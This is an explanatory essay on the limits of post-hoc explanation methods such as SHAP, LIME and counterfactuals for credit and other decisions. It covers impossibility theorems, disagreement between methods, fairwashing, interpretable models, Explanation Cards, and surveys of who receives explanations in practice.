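*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a separate set of proofs about whether a feature raises or lowers the score. The proofs cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it gives the features add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score in the reference group. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks that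 adds up slopes along a path from a baseline case to the person's own.

A model with a single feature shows where the trouble comes from. Completeness then fixes the attribution as

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

which compares the applicant with the average. If she scores above average, the number is positive, whether a little more income would raise her score or lower it.

The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the person's value, and some of the reference group must lie outside the range the question covers. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough. For any behaviour near the person that the user wants to detect or rule out, the class must include the models that behave that way nearby and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks satisfy this condition, but linear models do not.

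Suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution whether increasing a feature would raise the score. Let the specificity be her lowest chance of answering correctly over all models where it would, and the sensitivity her lowest chance over all models where it would not. A coin flip achieves one half for each. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the attribution achieves

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} > 1$$

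so in this worst-case sense nothing beats the coin. The proof starts from any behaviour near the person and any attribution value, and builds a model that has both. It does so by bending the model far away from her until the average comes out right.

Attributions can also mislead for models much too simple for the theorem to cover. Consider models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. For a suitable reference group, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign with a probability between one quarter and one half.

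Theorems about possible models don't show how trained models behave, so the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For twenty test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time within 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average when the feature was above its original value or below it. They then used the attributions to predict this direction and, in a second task, whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain slopes did much better on some of the tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

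LIME sometimes did better, which fits the mathematics, because the questions were about how the model behaves in cases close to the person's and LIME approximates the model only there. The choice between LIME and SHAP therefore matters a good deal, but the researchers found no way to know in advance which method would work for a given model.

### Different methods, different reasons

Lenders and developers can see that something is wrong by running two explanation methods on the same case. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One described an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which bankruptcy counted against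 denial. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Nearly all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

The researchers then measured disagreement in those terms among six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. One dataset covered 4,937 American criminal defendants, with seven features each and a high or low risk label from a commercial scoring system called COMPAS. For a neural network trained on these data, fourteen of the fifteen pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, meaning that features high on one list tended to be low on the other. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features each. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods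 agreed on the identity and position of fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. SHAP's −0.225 and LIME's 0.46 were both correct for the loan applicant's income. A developer who sees both numbers can look up what they mean, but an applicant gets only one of them, in a letter that says "the main reasons for our decision". Even the experts had little guidance for settling such disagreements. In a follow-up study, fourteen practitioners said they met them in their work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear approach.

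Counterfactual methods also disagree. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compared about 92,000 counterfactual explanations, found very high disagreement between methods, and concluded that someone choosing among several explanations could include or exclude a particular feature. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German loan data, using a single common type of model.

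Even a single method can give different explanations of the same decision. SHAP software usually draws a random sample from the reference group to save time, and a new sample can change the result. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP five times for each person on the same model, with 100 reference cases each time. In one example from the German data, two runs gave entirely different top three features for the same confident refusal. These were the loan's size, its duration and the applicant's existing credit lines in the first run, and savings, current account and credit history in the second.

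How often the top-ranked feature changes between runs depends on the data. With one type of neural network, the feature that ranked first overall also ranked first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs on the German data, but in only 70 per cent on a larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit. On that larger dataset, two runs had different top features in 43 per cent of comparisons, although the attributions themselves had changed very little. Hwang and colleagues suggest that several features had nearly equal attributions, so a small change was enough to reorder them. A letter that states the "main reason" would then give a different reason because of this small numerical difference.

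Making explanations more repeatable does not necessarily make them more accurate. Hwang and colleagues also summarised the reference group with a few typical cases instead of sampling it, and repeated runs agreed much more closely. But for a decision tree on the larger dataset, the top three features differed substantially from those computed with the full reference group in 89 per cent of comparisons, compared with 6 per cent for ordinary random samples.

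### Similar applicants, correlated features and people who do not exist

Two people with nearly identical files can also get very different explanations. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, citing earlier experiments by Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola, treats this as an unavoidable result of approximating a complex function with a simpler one, but the model itself can also be the cause. Take the model $g(x) = x - 100x^2$ again, and a second applicant who earns €100 more than the first, so that $x = 0.01$. Her score is $0.01 - 0.01 = 0$, the same as the first applicant's, but her slope is $1 - 2 = -1$, where the first applicant's was +1. The first applicant would read that more income helps, and the second that it hurts. Both slopes are exact, so the instability comes from the model.

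Correlated features cause a different problem. Income and the ratio of debt to income tend to move together, so a learning algorithm can often predict equally well by relying mainly on either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when such features are interchangeable, no ranking of features by importance can at once reflect each trained model, stay the same when the lender retrains it, and put every feature in order. Changing only the random starting point of the training can reverse the order of two such features up to half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

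Their theorem is about rankings for a whole model, and the ranking for one fixed model can still be correct. But the "main reason" given to an applicant may depend on random variation in training that has nothing to do with her or with lending. Averaging the rankings of 25 retrained models gives a stable answer, with ties between interchangeable features, but the lender used only one of those models to refuse her. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that a single group of correlated features is enough to make attributions to individual features fail, even for very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

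Correlation also makes many of the altered files in SHAP and LIME unrealistic. Suppose that every applicant with a high income has savings and nobody with a low income does. A lender could use a model that looks only at income, giving 0.2 for low and 0.8 for high. It could also use a model that looks only at savings, giving 0.2 without and 0.8 with. The two models score every real applicant identically. If half the reference group has a high income, a refused applicant's SHAP values are:

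| Model | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Uses income only | −0.3 | 0 |
| Uses savings only | 0 | −0.3 |

The rows differ only because the models give different scores to people with a high income and no savings, or the reverse, and there are no such people. Each row is faithful to its own model, but the applicant can't learn anything from the difference between them about how the lender treats real people. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that when two features are always equal, SHAP is uninformative even for simple step functions on a grid, although it is informative for step functions when the features vary freely.

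### Features without names

All of this assumes that the features mean something to the reader. An explanation can cite only the model's inputs, which may omit something important. Bordt and colleagues give a medical example. If smoking caused a patient's disease but the records contain only features such as age and blood pressure, an explanation may cite the patient's age. That explanation may describe the model correctly and still mislead the patient about the illness.

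It is unclear what counts as a feature in an image, as Bilodeau and colleagues note before settling on single pixels. No patient could make sense of a letter saying that a particular pixel counted towards a referral. Software can group neighbouring pixels into larger patches, but the results then depend on the grouping. When Krishna and colleagues used patches that followed the outlines of objects, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90. For two slope-based methods that ranked single pixels, the correlation was 0.001. These were different pairs of methods, so the patches may not explain the whole gap. A highlighted patch also shows a patient only which part of the scan the model's output was sensitive to, not what about that part mattered.

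### Explanations that look harmless

This section has so far assumed an honest lender. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging her own model, from adversarial ones, where the people giving and receiving the explanation want different things. A refused loan is an adversarial setting. The lender knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to prefer one that gives her no grounds to do so.

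Whoever provides the explanation can choose the method, the settings, the reference group and even the model, and each choice may be defensible. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, the SHAP values of a classifier that was right 96 per cent of the time were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

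A dishonest provider can alter a model's explanations without changing any actual decisions, by shaping how the model behaves on combinations of features that no real person has. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews experiments in which a model discriminated while both LIME and SHAP made it look fair. Researchers call this "fairwashing". In the example with income and savings, a lender who preferred not to mention income could deploy the model that uses savings without changing anyone's decision. An applicant could not tell this from an innocent choice of model.

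### Are these only worst cases?

The theorems show that some model in a large class fits the explanation and behaves wildly elsewhere. A serious objection is that developers do not pick models at random from such classes. Training may favour smoother functions, and then a slope or a LIME explanation could be a good guide most of the time. Günther and colleagues count a model as excluded only if the explanation makes it impossible, and they leave open whether a recipient who has seen many explanations could dismiss some models as very improbable. Their SHAP theorem for deep trees also assumes features that vary continuously, whereas real credit files contain many yes-or-no entries whose values thousands of people share.

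Some of the experiments support the reply. Bilodeau and colleagues found that LIME and slopes beat guessing on several tabular datasets, and they suspect that the networks trained on those datasets were quite simple. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed about as much or less on logistic regression, a simple model, than on a neural network. SHAP, however, did little better than guessing on trained networks, as well as in theory. Those were small networks trained on standard research datasets, and the test measured only the direction and size of local effects. The result may not carry over to a bank's model, but it shows that the failures are not confined to functions constructed for a proof.

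Every real model is finite, so its complexity has a limit, but that limit has to be tight to be any use to an applicant. The five-hundred-tree loan model, for example, is equivalent to one very deep tree. If each small tree runs three checks on an applicant, the combined tree has a depth of at most 1,500, so SHAP is formally informative for it. But the proof guarantees a difference only in samples of more than $2^{1500}$ people, a number with 452 digits. Smaller samples might also reveal something, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

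She would also have to know about the limit. The models $x$ and $x - 100x^2$ produce the same letter. If the lender uses the smooth one, her guess about a higher income will be right, but she cannot tell from the letter which one it uses. Someone who can run the model could find out by trying other inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model of known, limited steepness responds to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone with such access should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. That may go too far, because even an unreliable explanation can give an auditor or a developer a hint about where to look first, though an applicant who cannot run the model has no way to follow it up.

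## Can simpler models or added guarantees solve the problem?

A lender could switch to a model simple enough for a refused applicant to read. Or it could keep the complex model, test it on cases similar to hers, and tell her which conclusions she can safely draw.

### Replacing the complex model

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case for switching to simpler models. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong in some cases, because if an explanation always matched the model, a lender could discard the model and decide with the explanation. An explanation that matches the model for 90 per cent of people is wrong for one person in ten, and the people who receive it can't tell whether it is wrong for them.

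This argument holds for LIME, but it is too strong for counterfactual explanations, which can be exactly right about one applicant but uninformative about others. A readable model would deal with both problems.

One of Rudin's examples is a points score that estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
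| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 23-year-old with one prior arrest that was not under a local ordinance gets 1 point and a risk of 50.0 per cent. If a clerk entered that arrest twice, the score rises to 2 points and the risk to 73.1 per cent. The 23-year-old can work this out on paper, both for himself and for anyone else whose record he knows.

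A learning algorithm chose these items and points from data. Similar algorithms produce rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules. They look for the list $f$ that solves

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}(f) \right)$$

where the size is the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. This is a hard search, but a program called CORELS completed it in under a minute for data from Broward County, Florida. Its list has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, the commercial risk score, which needs more than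 130 items of information.

Fewer items also mean fewer chances for a mistake. If one entry in a hundred contains a typing error, about 73 per cent of files with 130 entries have at least one, compared with 3 per cent of files with three entries.

### How much accuracy it costs

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income and age. She argues that with limited data, many different models are usually almost equally accurate, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and an additive model by her own team won a prize.

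Large benchmarks are less kind to the simplest models. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods by how far each is from the best one on the same dataset. *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{improvability} = \frac{\text{error} - \text{lowest error of any method}}{\text{error}} \times 100\%$$

The gap averaged about 31 per cent for carefully tuned linear models and 9 per cent for XGBoost, the kind of model in the five-hundred-tree loan example. If a linear model's error on a dataset were 0.100, a 31 per cent gap would mean that the best method's error was 0.069.

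Complex models have improved since then. The best are now tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Such a network uses the old cases in a new table to predict the new ones directly. *TabAbax* (2026) introduces one with about 29 million learned numbers and reports TabArena results from October 2026, in which XGBoost has fallen to 36th of 99 methods and its average gap has grown to 18 per cent. The gap for linear models must have grown too, since the best methods now have lower errors.

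Linear models are the least flexible of the readable models. A generalised additive model replaces each feature's fixed weight with a curve and adds the results. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes points scores and linear models as special cases of this family. A loan applicant could use the income curve to see what any income would contribute to the prediction, and that contribution would be the same for every applicant. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which are additive models, did well throughout, although on yes-or-no predictions their lead was slight and no ranking held from one dataset to the next. The researchers did not test complex models for comparison, but they cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general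 trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

*XNNTab* (2025) compares XGBoost with logistic regression and decision trees on seven datasets. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On four datasets, the better of the two readable models came within 0.04 of XGBoost. On the other three, it was behind by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.19.

So the loss of accuracy can be negligible or large, and a lender has to measure it on its own data. Applicants would bear some of the consequences. If a readable model made one extra mistake per hundred decisions, a hundred more people among 10,000 applicants would get the wrong answer, some of them refused loans they would have repaid. Rudin replies that benchmarks keep the data fixed, whereas people who can read a model find and fix faults in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity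 grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data, and correcting the data helped more than changing the algorithm.

She suggests that the law could forbid a black box in some high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Few simple models on the recent leaderboards would exactly match a black box, so such a law would need to state how large a loss in performance is acceptable. Her weaker proposal avoids this difficulty by requiring organisations that use a black box to also report how well interpretable methods performed.

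Regulators would also have to decide which models count as interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a model that predicts by weighting earlier cases. On 55 datasets, it came within 0.12 percentage points of the accuracy of a comparable black box. In a loan decision, an analyst can see how much each earlier borrower counted. But a neural network still determines which borrowers are similar, and the applicant could not learn what to change from a list of earlier borrowers and their weights.

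### Images and text

Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Her group built a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts from its training images. For example, it labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. The network was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was derived from. The similarities determine the answer, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. But a patient shown two matching patches of a scan would still not know which features made the network match them.

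Her paper offers nothing comparable for language. A model that counts words can sort simple documents and remain readable, but no known readable model can interpret a job application or a doctor's notes as well as a large neural network can.

### What people do with a model they can see

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a visible, simple model helps the people who see it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In its simplest form the model was

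$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

In the first experiment, about 1,000 people saw a model that used either two or eight features, with its formula either visible or hidden. Another 252 had no model. The researchers chose ten ordinary apartments for which all versions gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

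People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with its workings hidden (p = 0.5), even though the model was more accurate than they were and following it would have helped them.

The last two apartments tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. Its formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. It valued a one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment at $1.19 million, when the real price was $649,000. People without a model came closer to the real price than people with one. For an invented one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, the model predicted about $1.5 million. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated figure than those who could not (p = 0.003), even though the formula showed where the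 error came from.

A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave much the same results. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. The fourth tested whether the formula makes people worse at this by distracting them from the apartment itself. Without a warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less, but the difference nearly disappeared when participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

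Participants in these experiments were members of the public, but they judged cases that were not their own, as an operator would. A loan applicant knows her own circumstances and might spot a strange entry sooner. The first result matters most for her, because she needs to predict the model to work out what a higher income would change. That result depended on the formula being short. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight features and their weights were worse at predicting the model than any other group, including those who saw no formula. A lender that published a thirty-feature linear model might therefore help its applicants very little.

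### Readable and still wrong

A model can be easy to read and still be unfair. Rudin mentions a parole score from 1928, designed by the criminologist Ernest Burgess, that anyone could follow but that counted being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant as a sign of risk. The Florida rule list treats young men differently from young women, and both modern examples predict arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. People who can see such a rule can object to specific parts of it, but seeing it does not oblige anyone to change it.

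A company can also keep a simple model secret. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS indicates that people could read the model if its owner released it. She regards the profit from secret models as the main obstacle to her proposal and sees no way around it except policy.

### Explanation Cards

A lender that keeps its complex model can still tell applicants more about it. Günther and colleagues propose that every explanation come with an Explanation Card, a plain-language statement of what the recipient can and cannot conclude. The provider has to run the necessary tests, because it has the model.

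Their example is a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her in a counterfactual explanation to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be fine, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more, but the bank guarantees neither. She may also assume that people like her get similar advice, which the bank doesn't guarantee either.

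Günther and colleagues turn each assumption into a condition that the bank can check. Let $f$ be the model's score, $t$ the threshold for approval, $x_0$ the applicant's present file and $x_C$ the file that the bank recommends. The conditions are:

- **Monotonicity:** going further in the recommended direction never undoes the approval. For the account balance, feature $j$, this means that $f(x_C + \lambda e_j) \ge t$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$, where $e_j$ stands for one extra dollar in the account.
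- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the approval survives other changes within stated limits. There are lower limits $l$ and upper limits $u$ around $x_C$, one pair for each feature, such that $f(x) \ge t$ for every file $x$ between them.
- **Stability around the input:** the same change works for similar people. There are limits around $x_0$ such that every file $x$ between them gets a refusal now and an approval after the same change, so that $f(x) < t \le f(x + (x_C - x_0))$.

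In her case the change $x_C - x_0$ is an extra $10,000 in the account. If the third condition holds, a similar applicant with $3,000 would get the loan if they had $13,000.

A counterfactual that meets either stability condition is informative in the sense defined in the previous section, but monotonicity alone does not make it so. Even when a model meets the definition, the limits can be too narrow to be useful to her. If the limits around $x_C$ allow ages from 31 to 36 and incomes from $48,000 to $60,000, her plan will work, but if the upper age limit is 33, she may save for two years and be refused again. The bank therefore has to print the limits on the card.

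### A card for a German loan

Günther and colleagues drew up a full card for an applicant in a German credit dataset. The bank refuses him because he has no savings and advises him to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. He then learns that:

- the advice holds as long as his savings are above 100 marks and he does not open a checking account;
- his housing and any other loans make no difference;
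- a change in his job, the number of people who depend on him, or some other feature may lead to another refusal;
- the bank refuses similar applicants for the same reason and gives them the same advice, if they are under 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 marks in savings.

This is much more useful than the advice alone. He probably would not have guessed that opening a checking account could lead the bank to refuse him the loan, and he might reasonably ask the bank why. But the card does not settle the question that the first applicant's plan raised. Age appears only in the description of similar applicants, so he cannot tell whether the advice will still hold after he turns 27. "Some other feature" could cover almost anything that happens to him before he reapplies. The card also describes only the current model, so he would need a separate promise that the bank will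 still be using it.

Because the model was a single decision tree, the researchers could work out these limits exactly. Each question on the way to an endpoint sets an upper or lower limit on some feature, and everyone within all the limits gets the same decision. A small tree is already readable, so the example does not show how well cards work for less readable models, where applicants need them most. In the five-hundred-tree loan model, keeping an applicant at the same endpoint of every tree could require up to 1,500 such limits, and the range that satisfies all of them may be tiny. The bank could search for a wider range in which the score changes but stays above the threshold, though this would take more computation.

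A lender could also build some of the guarantees into the model. If the model were monotonic in the account balance, the first condition would hold for every applicant without a separate test. The lender would still have to check what happens as she gets older.

### When no firm advice is possible

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP, for doctors checking a prediction of heart disease. For each feature, it plots the SHAP values of the fifty most similar patients. Dotted lines show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the software varies that feature for each patient. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to how a feature such as age affects the prediction. If they are far apart, the plot is not a reliable guide, and the card serves only as a warning. Because the lines are calculated from fifty actual patients, they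 are not proven limits for every possible patient.

A full card repeats this plot for every feature and lists the ranges of age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other measurements that define "similar". Günther and colleagues admit that these cards are more technical than the ones for counterfactuals, and hope that someone will develop simpler ones. Given what happened when people saw an eight-feature formula, a lender cannot assume that adding correct information will help a reader understand.

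Nobody has yet reported testing Explanation Cards on lay readers, which Günther and colleagues leave to future work. The nearest evidence comes from *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), in which 236 people saw a model's house-price predictions with different explanations or with none. People who saw counterfactuals in the form of ranges estimated the true prices better than people who saw no explanation. Single-point counterfactuals and feature importance scores brought no significant improvement, but the three kinds of explanation also did not differ significantly from one another. None of the explanations helped participants predict the model's output for new houses. Even so, people who had seen ranges were more willing than those without explanations to let the model decide for them, as long as they could see all the information about a house.

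## Who receives explanations in practice?

An Explanation Card can help an applicant only if her lender sends her one. Many organisations already run methods such as SHAP, but they often keep the results to themselves. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that 81 per cent of the financial firms using AI used an explanation method, and more than half used at least three. Those figures do not show who saw the explanations. The main evidence on that comes from interviews with people who build and run the models.

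### The interviews behind the claim

Bhatt and colleagues spoke to about fifty people at about thirty organisations, in two groups. The first was about twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, led these interviews and asked what the data scientists found hard about building and running models, and whether explanations would help.

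Most of them struggled with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain cases and which features they could drop. One suspected that five features might work as well as sixty. Several worried that after launch, applicants may gradually come to differ from the people in the training data. One organisation could measure how far each feature had drifted but wanted to know whether the model relied on the drifting features. Financial firms also needed their own risk and legal teams to approve every model, and hoped to use explanations to check that a small change in a file did not cause a large change in the score.

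Organisations whose models made decisions about people also wanted to explain those decisions to those affected, partly to comply with regulations. One company stressed the need to "show your work" when it gave customers reasons for underwriting decisions, and another wanted explanations so it could answer complaints.

The second group was about thirty people at about twenty organisations, most of them members of Partnership on AI. The researchers asked whether each organisation used explanations, what kind, and for whom. They published a selection of eight uses.

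| Field | Purpose of the model | Explanation | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Predicting loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Assessing risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Spotting malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Finance | Distributing cash | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Facial recognition | Detecting smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers |
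| Content moderation | Judging whether posts are positive or negative | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Healthcare | Access to Medicare | Counterfactual explanation | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Recognising objects in images | Smallest alteration that fools the model | Engineers |

Engineers are the recipients in five rows and other professionals in three. No row lists an affected person, although several of these models judge people's applications or posts. Bhatt and colleagues found the same order across all their interviews. Engineers and data scientists received explanations most often and mainly used them to check a model before launch. Experts such as loan officers and content moderators came next. Nobody they interviewed had put a global explanation into use. Executives often wanted explanations to meet their organisation's AI principles, but in some organisations the work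 had become a formality.

### Four cases

One of the study's anonymous organisations helps financial institutions explain their credit models. Before a model goes live, risk analysts use its SHAP values to check that it relies on the same features as a human would. The firm had also tried LIME, but found that LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. Matching intuition is a questionable test, because an accurate explanation should look strange if the model has learned something unusual.

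Loan officers can see the SHAP values, and the institutions' customer support staff can use them to tell a customer what went into a decision. The staff see each feature's direction and its percentage share of the total, as in "55% of the decision was decided by your age". But Bhatt and colleagues report that the firm does not show these explanations to end users, though it hopes to eventually. Customers may therefore hear these percentages only if they call.

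The percentages would not tell her much. In the two-feature loan example, the refused applicant with savings and a low income had SHAP values of −0.225 for income and +0.075 for savings. Without their signs, these add up to 0.30, so income accounts for 75 per cent and savings for 25 per cent. If the lender compared her only with other low-income applicants, the values would be 0 and +0.05. Staff would then have to tell her that her savings accounted for 100 per cent of her refusal, even though they counted in her favour. The percentages also do not show the size of the effects, since values a hundred times smaller would give the same shares.

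The driver-monitoring firm analyses video of people at the wheel to detect their facial expressions. Its engineers use heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output, but the drivers do not see them. For a smile detector, the engineers expect the mouth to be highlighted. Heatmaps revealed that a second model, trained on the same videos to detect raised cheeks, wrongly relied on the mouth too, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. But engineers have to inspect heatmaps one video at a time, and the firm found no useful way to combine them across 100 million frames. It has since turned to a design that is easier to interpret, in which separate networks detect signs such as yawning and closed eyes, and a simple model combines these signs to assess drowsiness.

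The third organisation works on applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It hopes to flag errors in an application and use counterfactual explanations to show how to correct them. An applicant could act on such an explanation at once, without changing anything about her life. But the table lists engineers as the recipients. They use the distance between each application and its counterfactual to compare models. A model is fragile if tiny changes reverse many of its decisions. The organisation also found that some counterfactuals involved impossible changes, so it built a screen where experts can rule those out.

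An insurer came closest to designing an explanation for the people its model assesses. It wanted to show drivers how it had priced the premiums of similar drivers, and to find these it used influence functions, which search for the training cases that most shaped a prediction. The influence of a past driver $z$ on the prediction for a present driver $x$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

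where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $L$ for its error on one driver. The term $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ measures how strongly the past driver's record pulls on those numbers during training. $H$ is a table of second derivatives that describes how the error curves as the numbers change. It has one row and one column for every adjustable number, so a model with a million of them needs a table with a trillion entries. The insurer found the calculation too slow to give drivers an answer.

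Once the calculation finished, many of the influential cases turned out to be outliers, past drivers unlike anyone else. This is probably because a model usually predicts a very unusual driver badly, which makes $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ large, and that term enters the score for every present driver. Any driver, however careful, who asked which past drivers had shaped their premium would therefore see some of the strangest records in the file. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for tracing a prediction to its training cases, but only one had put them into use.

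In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked who might want explanations of this kind. They interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in areas such as health and recruitment, and concluded that the key users were model developers. They then surveyed 31 developers, who generally preferred to see the effect of a group of training cases rather than a single one. But the researchers only recruited interviewees with at least a month's experience working with such systems. This ruled out a driver with a puzzling premium, so the study cannot show that drivers have no use for these explanations.

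### What fifty interviews can show

The study by Bhatt and colleagues has a similar weakness. About half of the second group were research scientists or engineers, who are likely to talk about debugging because it is part of their work. Another third were executives, and the rest were professors describing their consulting work. The researchers did not interview customers, and they do not mention interviewing the staff who write refusal letters.

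Most of the organisations belonged to a partnership set up to promote good practice in AI, so they were probably more interested in explanation than the average company. This bias strengthens the finding that they rarely explained decisions to the people affected, because other organisations are unlikely to have done better. It does not strengthen the comparison between engineers and operators, which depends on whom the researchers happened to ask.

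The table also does not count deployments. Its eight rows are a selection, so "five out of eight" does not mean that 62 per cent of explanations went to engineers. A smile detector in a test laboratory and a loan model that may have been used to assess hundreds of thousands of people each take up one row.

### Later surveys and interviews

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Position*, a paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They collected 617 papers on explainability from six meetings of the field's three main conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each. By the model's count, 77 per cent of the papers mainly proposed a new method, while 11 per cent included a study with human users. Only about 16 per cent dealt with models other than neural networks, although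 lenders often use collections of decision trees to assess loan applications.

The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. An error rate of that size could noticeably shift a figure as low as 11 per cent, but the share of papers with user studies was between 9 and 11 per cent at all six meetings. The share was nearly 20 per cent at two other conferences, on computer vision and language. The researchers left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so the figures better represent the people who invent explanation methods than everyone who studies those methods.

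Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations and asked each about a recent project. Respondents could give several answers.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intended audience | Machine learning researchers and practitioners | 61.8% |
| | Experts in another field | 50.0% |
| | Non-experts | 29.4% |
| Goal | Understanding patterns in data | 58.8% |
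| | Enhancing trust | 58.8% |
| | Debugging and improving the model | 52.9% |
| | Complying with regulations | 8.8% |
| Difficulty | Checking the quality of the explanation | 44.1% |
| | Explaining the results to end users | 44.1% |

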